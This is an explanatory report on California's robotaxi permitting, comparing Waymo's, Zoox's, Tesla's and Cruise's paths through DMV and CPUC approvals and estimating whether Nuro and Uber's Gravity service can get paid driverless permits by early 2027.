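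Airports already have the power that cities want, since a carrier needs an airport's permission to serve it. But an airport controls access to its own property, which a robotaxi can avoid, while city streets are part of a connected public network. In Nuro's case, San Francisco International Airport could refuse to admit the Gravitys, a power the city of San Jose lacks.

California has begun to give local governments more power to act after an autonomous vehicle causes a problem. From 2028, Senate Bill 1246 will let them impose fines of up to $10,000 when an autonomous vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The DMV's new rules already let emergency officials order autonomous vehicles out of an area. These powers address the most serious complaints about robotaxis without letting a city keep them out,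 but a fire crew may need the road clear in far less than 30 minutes.

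## How Waymo moved from testing to paid rides

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began testing with safety drivers in California in 2014 and received permission from the CPUC in August 2023 to sell driverless rides. It has since applied three more times, to sell rides in larger areas and in a new vehicle. The CPUC took 241 days to approve the original application and between 42 and 198 days to approve the later ones.

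Nuro needs the same final permit. But the DMV's rules are now stricter than they were for Waymo, and Nuro relies on Uber for work that Waymo does itself.

### Nine years from the first tests to driverless fares

Waymo received California's first driverless testing permit in October 2018. On 30 September 2021, the California DMV (2021) issued it a deployment permit for parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties. The permit allowed Waymo's cars to use roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour, in rain and light fog.

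Waymo needed permission from the CPUC as well as the DMV to carry paying passengers. On 28 February 2022, the CPUC (2022) allowed Waymo to charge for rides with a safety driver. On 18 November, the CPUC (2022) admitted Waymo to the Driverless Pilot, which allowed free rides without a safety driver.

Waymo kept its earlier permits as it gained new ones, and used them in different places. In San Francisco that winter, it could charge for rides with a safety driver, but driverless rides had to be free. In Los Angeles, its rides had safety drivers and were free. Its area for free driverless rides included parts of Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, the four cities where the driverless Gravitys began testing in 2026.

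Waymo applied on 12 December 2022 to sell driverless rides, 24 days after it joined the Driverless Pilot. It evidently did not wait for the results of its free public rides before applying. But the CPUC's review took so long that Waymo had been in the pilot for almost nine months by the time of the vote.

### Four requests to the CPUC

The five commissioners decide a company's first application for paid driverless rides, and staff can approve later changes.

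| Filed | Approved | Days | What Waymo wanted | Protests | Supportive responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 | To sell driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 1 | 38 |
| 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 | To add parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 5 | 81 |
| 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 | To add San José and more of the Peninsula | 0 | 23 |
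| 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 | To add areas in Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | 2 | 29 |

The number of protests does not explain how long Waymo waited for approval. The Los Angeles request was approved fastest even though it drew the most protests. The San José request took 12 days longer with no protests.

### Why the original application took eight months

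The CPUC approved Waymo's application in *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which also records most of the dates. Staff extended the usual 20-day response period for the year-end holidays, and again because San Francisco's two transport agencies wanted more time. The period closed on 30 January 2023, seven weeks after Waymo applied.

Staff then took more than three months to write a draft approval, which they sent out on 11 May. State law requires at least 30 days of public review before the commissioners vote. CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19144* (2023) is dated 29 June, apparently the planned date of the vote, but the commissioners did not vote until 10 August. The final resolution gives no reason for the six-week postponement. Together, the extra time for responses and the postponement account for about ten of the 34 weeks.

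San Francisco's transport agencies and its Mayor's Office on Disability filed the only protest. They asked the CPUC to keep Waymo's paid driverless cars out of downtown and off the roads at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in fixed steps. They also asked for new measures of driverless performance, which the public could review for 30 days before any expansion.

The city had recorded many cases of robotaxis blocking traffic. Most did not involve Waymo, but the city could not tell whether this was because Waymo's cars drove better or because they drove less. The companies had claimed confidentiality for much of the operating data they gave the CPUC, so the public saw only redacted versions. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation and the California Transit Association raised similar concerns without filing protests.

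CPUC staff ruled that San Francisco's protest was invalid because it was about policy that the commissioners had settled in 2020, but they responded to it anyway. The CPUC agreed that unplanned stops were dangerous, particularly near the city's more than 400 light-rail crossings that have only passive controls such as stop signs. But it said its rules set no limit on fleet size, and it would not narrow the area or hours that the DMV had already approved.

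The CPUC also criticised pickups and drop-offs far from the kerb, which can block traffic and make it harder for disabled passengers to reach the car. In Nuro's 2026 permit, the CPUC notes that cities may prohibit commercial vehicles from loading passengers more than 18 inches from the kerb.

### The dispute over Waymo's crash rate

San Francisco also argued that Waymo's cars appeared to have more injury crashes per mile than average human drivers. The city's analysis covered six months and an estimated 1.9 million miles, and apparently relied on two crashes, both with a safety driver on board. In one, a car rear-ended a Waymo waiting at a red arrow. In the other, the people in a passing car claimed that a Waymo had caused them to collide with a pickup truck, but Waymo said its car had touched neither vehicle.

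The CPUC was right that this was too little evidence. If human drivers injure someone about once every million miles, two injury crashes in 1.9 million miles would be consistent with a fleet about eight times safer than human drivers or one nearly four times as dangerous.

The same problem weakens the CPUC's own conclusion. The agency was "encouraged by the safety record in passenger service to date" because Waymo's driverless cars in California had not been in any collision that injured someone. That record was too short to show whether the service was safe, and the CPUC's rules did not make approval depend on any measure of past performance.

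The city also wanted an environmental review before approval. The CPUC replied that it needed data from the service to know whether a review was necessary.

The commissioners approved the application three to one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Six days later, San Francisco asked the CPUC to suspend the approval, and in September it asked for a rehearing. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* explains that a California appeal court upheld Waymo's permit in 2025, after finding that the application met the requirements the CPUC had set earlier. The ruling should make it harder for a city to overturn an approval for Nuro by arguing that those requirements are out of date.

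### Los Angeles and San José

The five protests against the Los Angeles request came from the City of South San Francisco, San Mateo County, Los Angeles's transport department, San Francisco's county transport agency and the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024) summarises their arguments, many of which concerned procedure. South San Francisco took no position on the expansion but wanted the public to be able to testify and submit evidence. San Francisco's transport agency wanted the commissioners to vote.

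Los Angeles wanted the CPUC to wait for the outcome of Senate Bill 915, which would have given cities more control over autonomous vehicles. The taxi workers argued that Waymo's Passenger Safety Plan did not adequately address the effects on emergency crews and the wider public. They also complained that Waymo had left out a cover sheet.

Staff rejected all five protests. They said their only task was to decide whether the updated safety plan met existing requirements, and that nobody had identified a factual dispute that a hearing could resolve. Several protesters asked the commissioners to review this decision, and the commissioners upheld it on 20 June 2024. Waymo's approval remained in effect during the review.

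San Mateo County's protest could be a warning for Nuro, which may test the Gravity without a driver in that county. The county first complained that Waymo had not spoken to its leaders or staff, then corrected itself because Waymo had met three of its supervisors and the County Executive. Such meetings do not guarantee support, but they make it harder for local officials to argue that a company has ignored them.

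The American Council of the Blind backed Waymo's Los Angeles expansion but wanted the CPUC to start work on accessibility standards at the same time.

On 22 February 2024, Insurance Journal's *California Puts Waymo Robotaxi Expansion Application on Hold Until June 19* linked the CPUC's suspension of the request to growing concern about safety. Waymo called the suspension a standard part of the review. The CPUC approved the request eight days after the article, which supports Waymo's account. The CPUC describes the end of a suspension as the latest date for a decision, and staff can decide earlier.

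A year later, the San José request drew support from Mayor Matt Mahan, business groups and charities. Several local supporters wanted more transport for the 2026 Super Bowl and World Cup, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025).

### Why the 2026 expansion took longer

The 2026 request was much larger than the previous two. It opened service in 18 counties, from Sonoma to San Diego, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). It also added the Ojai, a minivan that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds for Waymo.

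San Diego's transit system and its taxi committee had filed protests by 17 February. Waymo replied a week later that neither had criticized its safety plan. Staff rejected both, as they had the earlier protests.

On 1 May, three months after Waymo filed its request, the CPUC asked the company for more information about children riding alone and major disruptions. Waymo answered in two weeks, and a further public comment period ended on 28 May without protests.

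Staff then took another 78 days to approve the request. They had suspended it in February until 27 June and later extended the suspension to 25 September, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026). Staff did not explain the delay in the approval letter. The new vehicle, the number of new areas, and the questions about children and disruptions may all have contributed, but the questions and the extra comment period took only four weeks.

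Waymo was also slower to apply. It had filed its two previous requests within nine days of the DMV's approval, but this time it waited 68 days. It got permission to charge fares almost nine months after the DMV's approval, compared with about two months for San José.

The wording of the approval also changed. In 2024 and 2025, staff found Waymo's safety plan both complete and "reasonable for its planned service", but in 2026 they wrote only that it was complete. This may be a difference in drafting, but if staff no longer judge whether an updated plan is reasonable, their review has narrowed.

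### Waymo's steps beside Nuro's

| Permit or programme | Waymo | Nuro |
|---|---|---|
| DMV drivered testing permit | 2014 | 2017 |
| DMV driverless testing permit | October 2018 | April 2020 for delivery vehicles; April 2026 for the Gravity |
| DMV deployment permit | September 2021 | December 2020 for delivery vehicles; none announced for the Gravity |
| CPUC Drivered Pilot (free, with a safety driver) | Before February 2022 | 7 May 2026 |
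| CPUC Drivered Deployment (paid, with a safety driver) | February 2022 | None announced |
| CPUC Driverless Pilot (free, driverless) | November 2022 | None announced |
| CPUC Driverless Deployment (paid, driverless) | August 2023 | None announced |

Nuro received its first DMV deployment permit nine months before Waymo did. The permit covered deliveries in nine cities (CREtech, 2020), and Nuro did not apply to the CPUC to carry passengers until 9 April 2026. The CPUC approved that application, for a Drivered Pilot permit, in 28 days. Approval for paid driverless rides involves much more review, so the 28 days don't indicate how long it would take.

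### What has changed in the law

When Waymo received its deployment permit in 2021, the California DMV required it to certify that it had tested its cars and was satisfied that they were safe. The DMV also required insurance, a plan for dealing with the police and a description of the conditions in which the cars could operate. It did not require a minimum mileage or a safety case.

Nuro has to provide both the test miles and the safety case, although it probably needs only 25,000 test miles to add the Gravity to its permit. A minimum like this would probably not have delayed Waymo, which drove an estimated 1.9 million miles in the six months that San Francisco analysed. It is unclear how many of those miles were driverless. The safety case is probably the larger change, because the company must explain to the DMV why its cars should be safe instead of only certifying that they are.

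The CPUC's requirements have changed much less. Nuro's Passenger Safety Plan will have to cover the same seven subjects as Waymo's first plan, plus shared rides if Uber wants to sell them. A first applicant's 30 days of operation in California must come after it receives its DMV deployment permit. This rule did not delay Waymo, which had held its permit for 14 months when it applied. It could delay Nuro if the CPUC counts the 30 days from the DMV's approval of the Gravity.

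The CPUC publishes safety plans so that people can comment on them and compare them with what the company does. Nuro can therefore read Waymo's plans and the questions raised about them before it writes its own, an advantage Waymo lacked.

### One company or three

Waymo develops its own driving software, holds the permits and sells rides through its own app, but Jaguar and Zeekr build its cars. Regulators are therefore already familiar with a separate company building the cars, as Lucid does for the Gravity service.

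Uber's role is new, so Waymo's approvals cannot show how the CPUC will treat it. When the CPUC (2025) opened its current rulemaking, it listed partnerships between autonomous vehicle operators and other licensed passenger carriers as one subject to consider.

The division of work could also slow Nuro down. Waymo could answer the CPUC's questions about children and disruptions by itself, while Nuro would need Uber's help.

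### Which of Waymo's steps can Nuro skip?

Before Waymo charged for driverless rides, it charged for rides with a safety driver and gave free driverless rides. Neither step was required. When the CPUC approved Waymo's application, it wrote that its rules did not prescribe any "particular progression" through its programmes. Nuro could apply directly for paid driverless service once the DMV approves the Gravity for deployment.

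Paid rides with a safety driver are probably the easier step to skip. They gave Waymo 17 months of experience with fares before it could charge for driverless rides, but Uber already knows how to set prices and collect payments. Nuro would also need another CPUC permit and have to pay a safety driver for every trip. Waymo received its permit for these rides five months after the DMV cleared it for deployment, so the extra step might not bring in money quickly.

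Free driverless rides would be more useful to Nuro because they would show whether passengers can find the car and get a prompt answer when they need help. Rides by Uber employees could show some of this, but employees may know the system better than ordinary customers and be more patient with it. The CPUC cited Waymo's good record with passengers when it approved the company's application, although it had not required one.

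### Airports

Permission to sell rides in a city does not include its airport. The CPUC approved Waymo's paid driverless service in San José in May 2025, and Waymo notified the agency on 15 September that San José Mineta International Airport had separately agreed to admit the service (Waymo, 2025). The Gravity service would need its own agreement with each airport, including those where Waymo already operates.

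In September 2026, Commissioner Baker also proposed requiring companies that sell driverless rides to explain in their safety plans how they would handle airport-specific risks. Companies already serving an airport would get 30 days under the proposal to update their plans. It is unclear whether the commissioners kept this requirement when they voted on airport service in December.

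## How Zoox, Tesla, Cruise and other operators fared

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, obtained a DMV deployment permit sometime between 30 July and 5 November 2026, but its rides in California are still free. Tesla charges its California passengers, which it can do only because a person drives the car. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had all the permits that Nuro still needs, but lost the use of them 75 days after the CPUC's last approval.

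### Why Zoox needed federal exemptions

An autonomous vehicle needs California's permission to use the state's roads, and it must also meet federal rules on how vehicles are built. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes and enforces. Many of these standards are written for vehicles with a human driver. For example, the braking standard is written for a vehicle with a brake pedal, and the defrosting standard is written for one whose driver has to see through the windscreen.

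Zoox's vehicle has no pedals, steering wheel or driver's seat. Its four passengers sit facing each other, and it can travel in either direction without turning around. CBT News reported that Zoox originally certified that this design met the federal standards. Zoox later sought exemptions from them.

In August 2025, NHTSA gave Zoox an exemption under a programme it had opened to American-built vehicles in April. Zoox could now demonstrate its vehicles on public roads and give rides, but could not charge for them.

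Zoox petitioned for a commercial exemption in the same month, arguing that its vehicles would be at least as safe as those with human drivers. NHTSA asked for public comments seven months later, according to Claims Journal's *US Seeks Comment on Zoox Petition to Deploy Robotaxis Without Steering Wheels* (2026). The agency granted the exemption on 30 July 2026, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*. The exemption covers eight federal standards and allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

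That limit is well above Zoox's fleet of 105 vehicles in July, but far below the maximum of 10,000 a year that its factory near San Francisco can reportedly build.

### Why the Gravity needs no exemption

The Gravity robotaxi keeps its steering wheel, pedals and driver's seat. Waymo's cars also have ordinary controls, and Tolomia notes that Waymo has not needed an exemption like Zoox's.

Under the California DMV's deployment rules, a company whose vehicle has no manual controls must show that the vehicle either meets every applicable federal standard or has an exemption from NHTSA. Nuro only has to certify that the Gravity meets the standards and that the self-driving equipment does not disable any safety system the standards require. The second certification matters because the partners are adding sensors and computers to an existing car. If NHTSA found that the equipment had disabled a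 required system, the DMV could suspend Nuro's permit immediately.

Keeping the manual controls spares Nuro a federal review that took Zoox almost a year. It also avoids a limit of 2,500 cars a year, under which the partners would need 14 years to put their planned 35,000 Gravitys on the road.

The controls would also be useful if something went wrong. The DMV can order a company to put a test driver or support worker back in its vehicles. In a Gravity, that person could drive, so the service could continue with a safety driver. A Zoox vehicle has no steering wheel, so a worker on board could help the passengers but not drive.

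### Zoox's California permits

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | DMV driverless testing permit for part of Foster City |
| 19 July 2023 | Application to the CPUC for a Driverless Pilot permit |
| Autumn 2025 | Free rides for selected members of the public in San Francisco |
| 30 July 2026 | Federal exemption for commercial service |
| By 5 November 2026 | DMV deployment permit |
| None announced | CPUC Driverless Deployment permit |

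Zoox received its driverless testing permit five months after Nuro did. VentureBeat's *Zoox gains approval to test autonomous vehicles without safety drivers in California* (2020) reported that Zoox was the fourth company to get one. The DMV later added part of San Francisco's South of Market district to the permit, according to an older version of the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*.

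Zoox's unusual vehicle also complicated its dealings with the CPUC. Charter-party carriers normally need commercial registration for their vehicles, but Zoox ran its robotaxis on manufacturer plates. Zoox's *Request for Exemption to Requirement for Commercial Registration* asked the CPUC to waive the rule for the pilot, and the CPUC did so in February 2025. That August, Zoox (2025) wrote to the CPUC again to update its exemptions from other charter-party rules, citing its new federal exemption.

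Tolomia reported on 30 July 2026 that Zoox still needed deployment permits from both the California DMV and the CPUC. By 5 November, the DMV had added Zoox to its list of companies permitted to deploy. The list does not include the approval date, but the DMV must have approved Zoox within 14 weeks of the federal exemption.

That interval is short by the DMV's timetable, since its two stages of checking an application can take 12 weeks. Zoox probably could not complete its application without the commercial exemption, but the short interval suggests that it submitted the rest earlier, which it could do because the DMV gives applicants a year to supply missing documents.

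The list also does not show whether Zoox had to meet the new mileage minimum. Zoox had no earlier deployment permit, so the April 2026 rules would have required 50,000 miles of driverless testing unless it applied before the rules changed and the DMV reviewed its application under the old ones.

Either way, the minimum probably didn't delay Zoox. Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*, which tracks data that companies send to the CPUC, counts 50,433 driverless trips by Zoox in the second quarter of 2026. At an average of one mile per trip, Zoox would have driven more than 50,000 miles. Its approval is therefore weak evidence of how the DMV will treat Nuro, which probably needs an amendment and 25,000 miles.

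The tracker also counts 935 stoppage incidents in Zoox's driverless service during the same quarter, or about one for every 54 trips. Some of the stops may have happened between trips, and the count does not show how long they lasted or whether they blocked anyone.

Zoox also received the approval despite a recall. In July 2026, it recalled the software on its whole fleet after one of its vehicles drove into an active fire scene. The software could fail to detect heavy smoke. The vehicle braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, and a Zoox employee then guided it out remotely. Tolomia places the incident in Las Vegas, but *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* (Maxwell, 2026) notes that the recall report gave no location and points to a garage fire in San Francisco's Mission District on 20 June. Under the DMV's rules, an open recall of the driving system is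 a reason to suspend a permit immediately, but only for the affected vehicles. Zoox had updated its software by the end of July.

### What Zoox still cannot do

Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas after the federal exemption, but not in San Francisco. On 7 December 2026, Maxwell reported that Zoox had added eight neighbourhoods to its San Francisco service and now ran from 7 a.m. to 2 a.m. every day. Only members of its early rider programme can ride in the new neighbourhoods. They ride for free in exchange for feedback, and Zoox has given no date for opening to everyone.

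Zoox's robotaxi began driving in Santa Monica in November. Its passengers there are employees and their families and friends, according to *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026). The CPUC counts families and friends as members of the public, so Zoox needs its Driverless Pilot permit to carry them. Nuro has not announced such a permit, so it could not offer the same rides in a driverless Gravity.

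Zoox still needs the CPUC's approval to offer paid rides in California, and has not announced an application. The 25 February 2026 version of the CPUC's application status page predates Zoox's DMV permit, so it cannot show whether Zoox has applied since receiving the permit.

Zoox's dates still give a rough idea of how long the last stage may take. A new applicant must operate for 30 days after receiving its DMV permit, and the CPUC took 209 days to approve Cruise's first application. A review of the same length would end in late March 2027 if the DMV had approved Zoox the day after the federal exemption, or in early July if the approval came on 5 November. The CPUC could be faster, particularly if nobody protests. But Zoox is ahead of Nuro, which has not announced DMV approval to deploy the Gravity.

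### Tesla's paid rides with human drivers

Tesla charges for rides in California under an ordinary charter-party permit. A human driver sits at the wheel and may use Tesla's driver assistance software. That software is a Level 2 system, which a person must supervise at all times. California therefore does not treat the car as an autonomous vehicle, so Tesla needs no deployment permit from either agency for these rides.

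Tesla Robotaxi LLC also has a drivered testing permit, according to the California DMV's list of 23 October 2026. The permit allows Tesla to test an autonomous system with a test driver. Tesla may not charge for these test rides, though it can charge for other rides in California. To carry the public for free during tests, it would need a CPUC Drivered Pilot permit.

By early November, Tesla was on neither the DMV's driverless testing list nor its deployment list. InsideEVs reported in May that the company had not applied for a driverless testing permit. The DMV lists only companies it has approved, so Tesla could have applied since May and still be waiting for a decision.

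Tesla would first have to drive 50,000 autonomous miles under its testing permit, a stage Nuro has already passed. Miles from Tesla's paid service would not count, no matter how much the software steered, because the cars were not operating as autonomous vehicles.

Uber could not use Tesla's arrangement to charge fares early for rides driven by Nuro's software. Nuro designs its system as Level 4, and a Level 4 car counts as an autonomous vehicle even when a safety driver is watching it, so the DMV's ban on fares during testing applies whenever Nuro's software is driving. Uber could sell rides in a Gravity that a person drove manually, but Nuro would learn little about its software from them.

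Under this distinction, a company may charge passengers for rides in a car with a Level 2 system, while a company testing a Level 4 system with a driver may not, even though both cars steer themselves while a person watches. The company with the Level 2 system also avoids the DMV's monthly testing reports and special qualifications for test drivers. The rules differ because a Level 2 system is designed to depend on its driver permanently, while a company testing a Level 4 system is preparing to remove the driver. In both cars, however, the passenger's immediate safety depends on an attentive human.

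Under the California DMV's rules, a manufacturer such as Tesla may not advertise a car for sale or lease as autonomous unless the car meets the legal definition and the manufacturer had a deployment permit when it built the car. The ban also covers terms likely to make a reasonable person believe that the car is autonomous. It does not mention advertisements for rides.

### WeRide, Tensor and AutoMo

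California allows six companies to test vehicles without a safety driver. Waymo, Zoox and Nuro also have DMV deployment permits, although Nuro's appears to cover only delivery vehicles. The other three, WeRide, Tensor and AutoMo, don't have deployment permits, so they cannot offer paid driverless rides.

WeRide may test in San José and Santa Clara during the day, at up to 50 miles per hour. Tensor may test at any hour, but only in San José and at up to 45 miles per hour. AutoMo's permit covers parts of San Francisco and Sunnyvale. WeRide and Tensor therefore share part of Nuro's testing area, and AutoMo can test without a driver in San Francisco, where Nuro cannot.

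A driverless testing permit does not necessarily lead to anything more. WeRide's entry in an older version of the DMV's list has the same two cities, hours and speed limit. The permit may have been all WeRide needed, since a company can test in California while planning to sell its technology elsewhere.

### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise was the first company the CPUC allowed to sell driverless rides. It applied on 5 November 2021, and the approval took effect on 2 June 2022. On 10 August 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, and approved Waymo's paid service the same day.

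Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. It found the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise first showed it video that ended when the car stopped, before the dragging began. Cruise said it had shown the full video. The CPUC then suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers.

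Cruise could still test with safety drivers, because the DMV left that permit in place. But it never returned to paid driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. An August 2026 copy of the CPUC's permit list still showed Cruise's Drivered Deployment permit as suspended.

The dragging exposed a fault in the software, which had not recognised that a person was under the car. The dispute over the video was about whether the DMV could trust what the company told it, which a software update could not settle. Regulators get most of their evidence from companies, so a company that misleads them also casts doubt on its earlier reports and certifications.

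### The DMV's powers since April 2026

The April 2026 rules explicitly allow the California DMV to restrict a deployment permit when it thinks a full suspension is unnecessary. The DMV can limit a fleet's size, operating area and speed, and the weather in which it drives. In August 2023 the DMV asked Cruise to reduce its fleet, and under the new rules it could order such a reduction.

The grounds for restricting, suspending or revoking a deployment permit include a lapse in insurance, an unreasonable safety risk, misleading information from the company or its contractors, and failure to answer the agency's questions on time.

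The DMV can skip the usual 30 days' notice if the cars pose an imminent hazard, or if the company has misrepresented safety information or used autonomous functions that it left out of its application. The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force until then, so a robotaxi service could be off the road for more than three weeks before its hearing.

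The California DMV can also open an inquiry based on a credible report from the public, including one on a public website. For example, if a passer-by filmed a robotaxi running a red light, the agency could demand the company's footage, the software version and a list of similar incidents.

Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to alert the DMV by issuing notices of noncompliance. The officer records the time, place and alleged violation, and confirms that the car was driving itself. An officer who has stopped the car can leave the notice where the company keeps the registration and insurance documents.

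The DMV's regulations do not attach a fine to the notices, although the DMV described them as a way to "cite" companies, so a notice is closer to an official complaint than to a traffic ticket. Its effect depends on whether the DMV asks for more information, finds a pattern and then restricts the permit.

### Waymo's removal from the freeways

The DMV used its power to impose an immediate restriction in November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. From 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, as Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*.

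| | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A robotaxi dragged a pedestrian after a collision | Robotaxis entered a construction closure, and one tried to pass police |
| Injuries | A pedestrian was seriously hurt | None in the construction closure, according to Waymo |
| Time until the DMV's order | 22 days | 6 days |
| What the company had to stop | All driverless rides and tests | Driverless rides and tests on freeways |
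| What could continue | Tests with a safety driver | Driverless rides and tests on other roads |

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, but still provided more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets across all its cities. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the company linked the stoppage to its recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

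There was a good case for a narrow restriction because Waymo's cars had shown a specific weakness on one type of road, and a full suspension would also have removed them from streets where the DMV had not identified the same hazard. An agency that can impose only a full suspension may also wait until someone is badly hurt before acting. The DMV used its narrower power within a week of incidents that had injured nobody.

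The DMV had restricted Waymo before. After its cars entered freeway construction zones in May, the company stopped its freeway rides, recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. The DMV lifts a restriction when the company convinces it that the problem is solved, but Waymo's cars made a similar mistake about three months after returning to the freeways. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the November incidents happened despite "a prior restriction and corrective actions". The DMV will now lift the ban only if Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

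The order took effect six days before a newspaper report made it public. The DMV's restriction rules do not require the agency to announce such orders, so passengers may not know that the DMV considers part of a service hazardous until the company changes its routes or a journalist finds out.

The order does not affect the driverless Gravitys, which are limited to 45 miles per hour and do not use the freeways at normal speeds. But both incidents happened in or near Nuro's testing area. If Nuro asks to add freeways to its permit, the DMV is likely to ask how its cars handle construction zones.

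### What a suspension would mean for Uber

Zoox and Waymo run the services for which they hold permits. If the DMV suspended or restricted Nuro's permit for the Gravity service, it would send the order to Nuro, but Uber or its fleet partners would own the idle cars and Uber would have to deal with the customers. Nuro would have to tell the cars' owners about the order and the reasons for it. Only the manufacturer has a right to a hearing, so Uber could not demand one to get its cars back on the road.

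The DMV can also suspend Nuro's permit if a contractor or other representative gives the agency misleading information. If Uber's support staff or a fleet company handled an incident, Nuro would depend on their records when it reported to the DMV. An incomplete account from one of them could put the permit for every Gravity at risk, including those with other owners.

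## Whether the permits can be in place by the first quarter of 2027

Uber probably cannot sell driverless rides in the Gravity by 31 March 2027. Nuro may already have enough test miles to apply, but it still needs approval from the DMV and then from the CPUC. The CPUC's commissioners spent at least 209 days on each company's first application for paid driverless service. Free driverless rides for the public are more likely by that date.

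### Has Nuro applied?

Electrek reported on 8 May 2026 that Nuro still needed the DMV's approval to deploy the Gravity and the CPUC's approval for driverless ride-hailing, and had not applied for either. The partners announced a new launch date on 24 November, but none of the accounts by Kothari, Faisal and GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) mentions a pending application.

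Nuro could have applied to the DMV without announcing it. The DMV has to give public notice at least 30 days before it approves a vehicle that needs no driver, but it may check the paperwork before giving that notice.

An application to the CPUC would be easier to notice, because the CPUC commits to adding every new advice letter to its status page within 30 days. The page's 25 February 2026 version lists six letters, two from Cruise and four from Waymo.

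Nuro is unlikely to have started the CPUC's review before November. A company needs its DMV deployment permit first, and on 5 November the California DMV still listed the Gravity only for testing. If the DMV approved the car the next day and Nuro wrote to the CPUC at once, the agency would have 145 days until the end of March. Nuro could start the review without waiting for the DMV only if the CPUC accepted its old delivery permit as the basis for a passenger service.

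### The order of the steps

| Step | What has to come first | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Test miles | DMV testing permits, which Nuro has | Depends on the fleet |
| DMV approval to deploy the Gravity | The required miles | At least 30 days from public notice; the two stages of checking can take 12 weeks |
| 30 days of operation in California | The DMV deployment permit | 30 days |
| CPUC approval of paid driverless rides | The DMV permit and the 30 days | At least 50 days for public comment; 209 and 241 days for Cruise's and Waymo's first applications |

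Nuro can do much of the other work while it waits for the DMV. It can write the Passenger Safety Plan, agree with Uber on who answers passengers' calls, arrange the lease and insurance, and apply for permission to give free driverless rides. It can also register the cars as commercial vehicles. The exemption from commercial registration that the CPUC (2026) gave Nuro in May applies only to the pilot programme and lasts no more than 12 months.

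The two approvals are much harder to overlap. If Nuro applied to the DMV on 4 January 2027 and both agencies acted on the first day the rules allow, the DMV would publish its notice immediately and approve the Gravity on 3 February. Nuro would complete its 30 days of operation on 5 March and write to the CPUC that day. The public would have 20 days to respond, and staff would publish a draft approval as soon as that period ended. The commissioners would vote on 24 April, after the 30 days of public review that state law requires and more than three weeks after the end of the first quarter.

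On this schedule, Nuro would have to apply to the DMV by 11 December 2026 to get a vote by 31 March 2027. If the CPUC counted the 30 days from the 2020 delivery permit, Nuro would already have completed them, and the deadline would move to 10 January 2027. Both dates assume that CPUC staff need no time to write the draft.

On a slower but more plausible schedule, the permits would not be in place until late 2027. If the DMV took 12 weeks to review an application filed in early January, it would approve the Gravity around the end of March. Nuro could then write to the CPUC around the end of April. If the CPUC's review took as long as Cruise's or Waymo's first, it would end between late November and late December.

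### How quickly Nuro could drive the miles

The number of miles Nuro needs depends on whether the DMV treats the application for the Gravity as an amendment to the 2020 delivery permit or as an original application. An amendment seems more likely.

An original application requires 50,000 miles without a safety driver. The fleet would have to average about 1,350 miles a day to drive them in the 37 days between 24 November and 31 December. With 100 cars, each car would drive 13.5 miles a day, which takes about 40 minutes at 20 miles per hour.

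This calculation assumes that all 100 cars drive without a safety driver every day. Kothari reports that the driverless tests include more than 100 Gravitys, but not how many are on the road at once. If only ten cars drove each day, each would need to cover 135 miles, which would take nearly seven hours at the same speed. Nuro's permit allows testing at any hour, so ten cars could still cover the distance, but the schedule would leave little room for breakdowns or pauses to fix software faults.

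An amendment requires 25,000 miles, and miles driven with a safety driver count toward that total. Nuro tested the Gravity with safety drivers for about 11 months before the November announcement. To reach 25,000 miles in that time, its whole California fleet had to average only about 75 autonomous miles a day. It very probably did, in which case Nuro could have met the minimum before removing any safety drivers.

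Reaching the total mileage is easier than meeting the requirement that the miles extend throughout the operational design domain for which Nuro applies. The first four cities for driverless tests are all in Santa Clara County, so even 50,000 miles there would not support an original application that included San Mateo County. The partners plan to add more cities in 2027. Nuro would therefore have to choose between applying early for a small area and waiting to apply for a larger one under the original route, but not under the amendment route.

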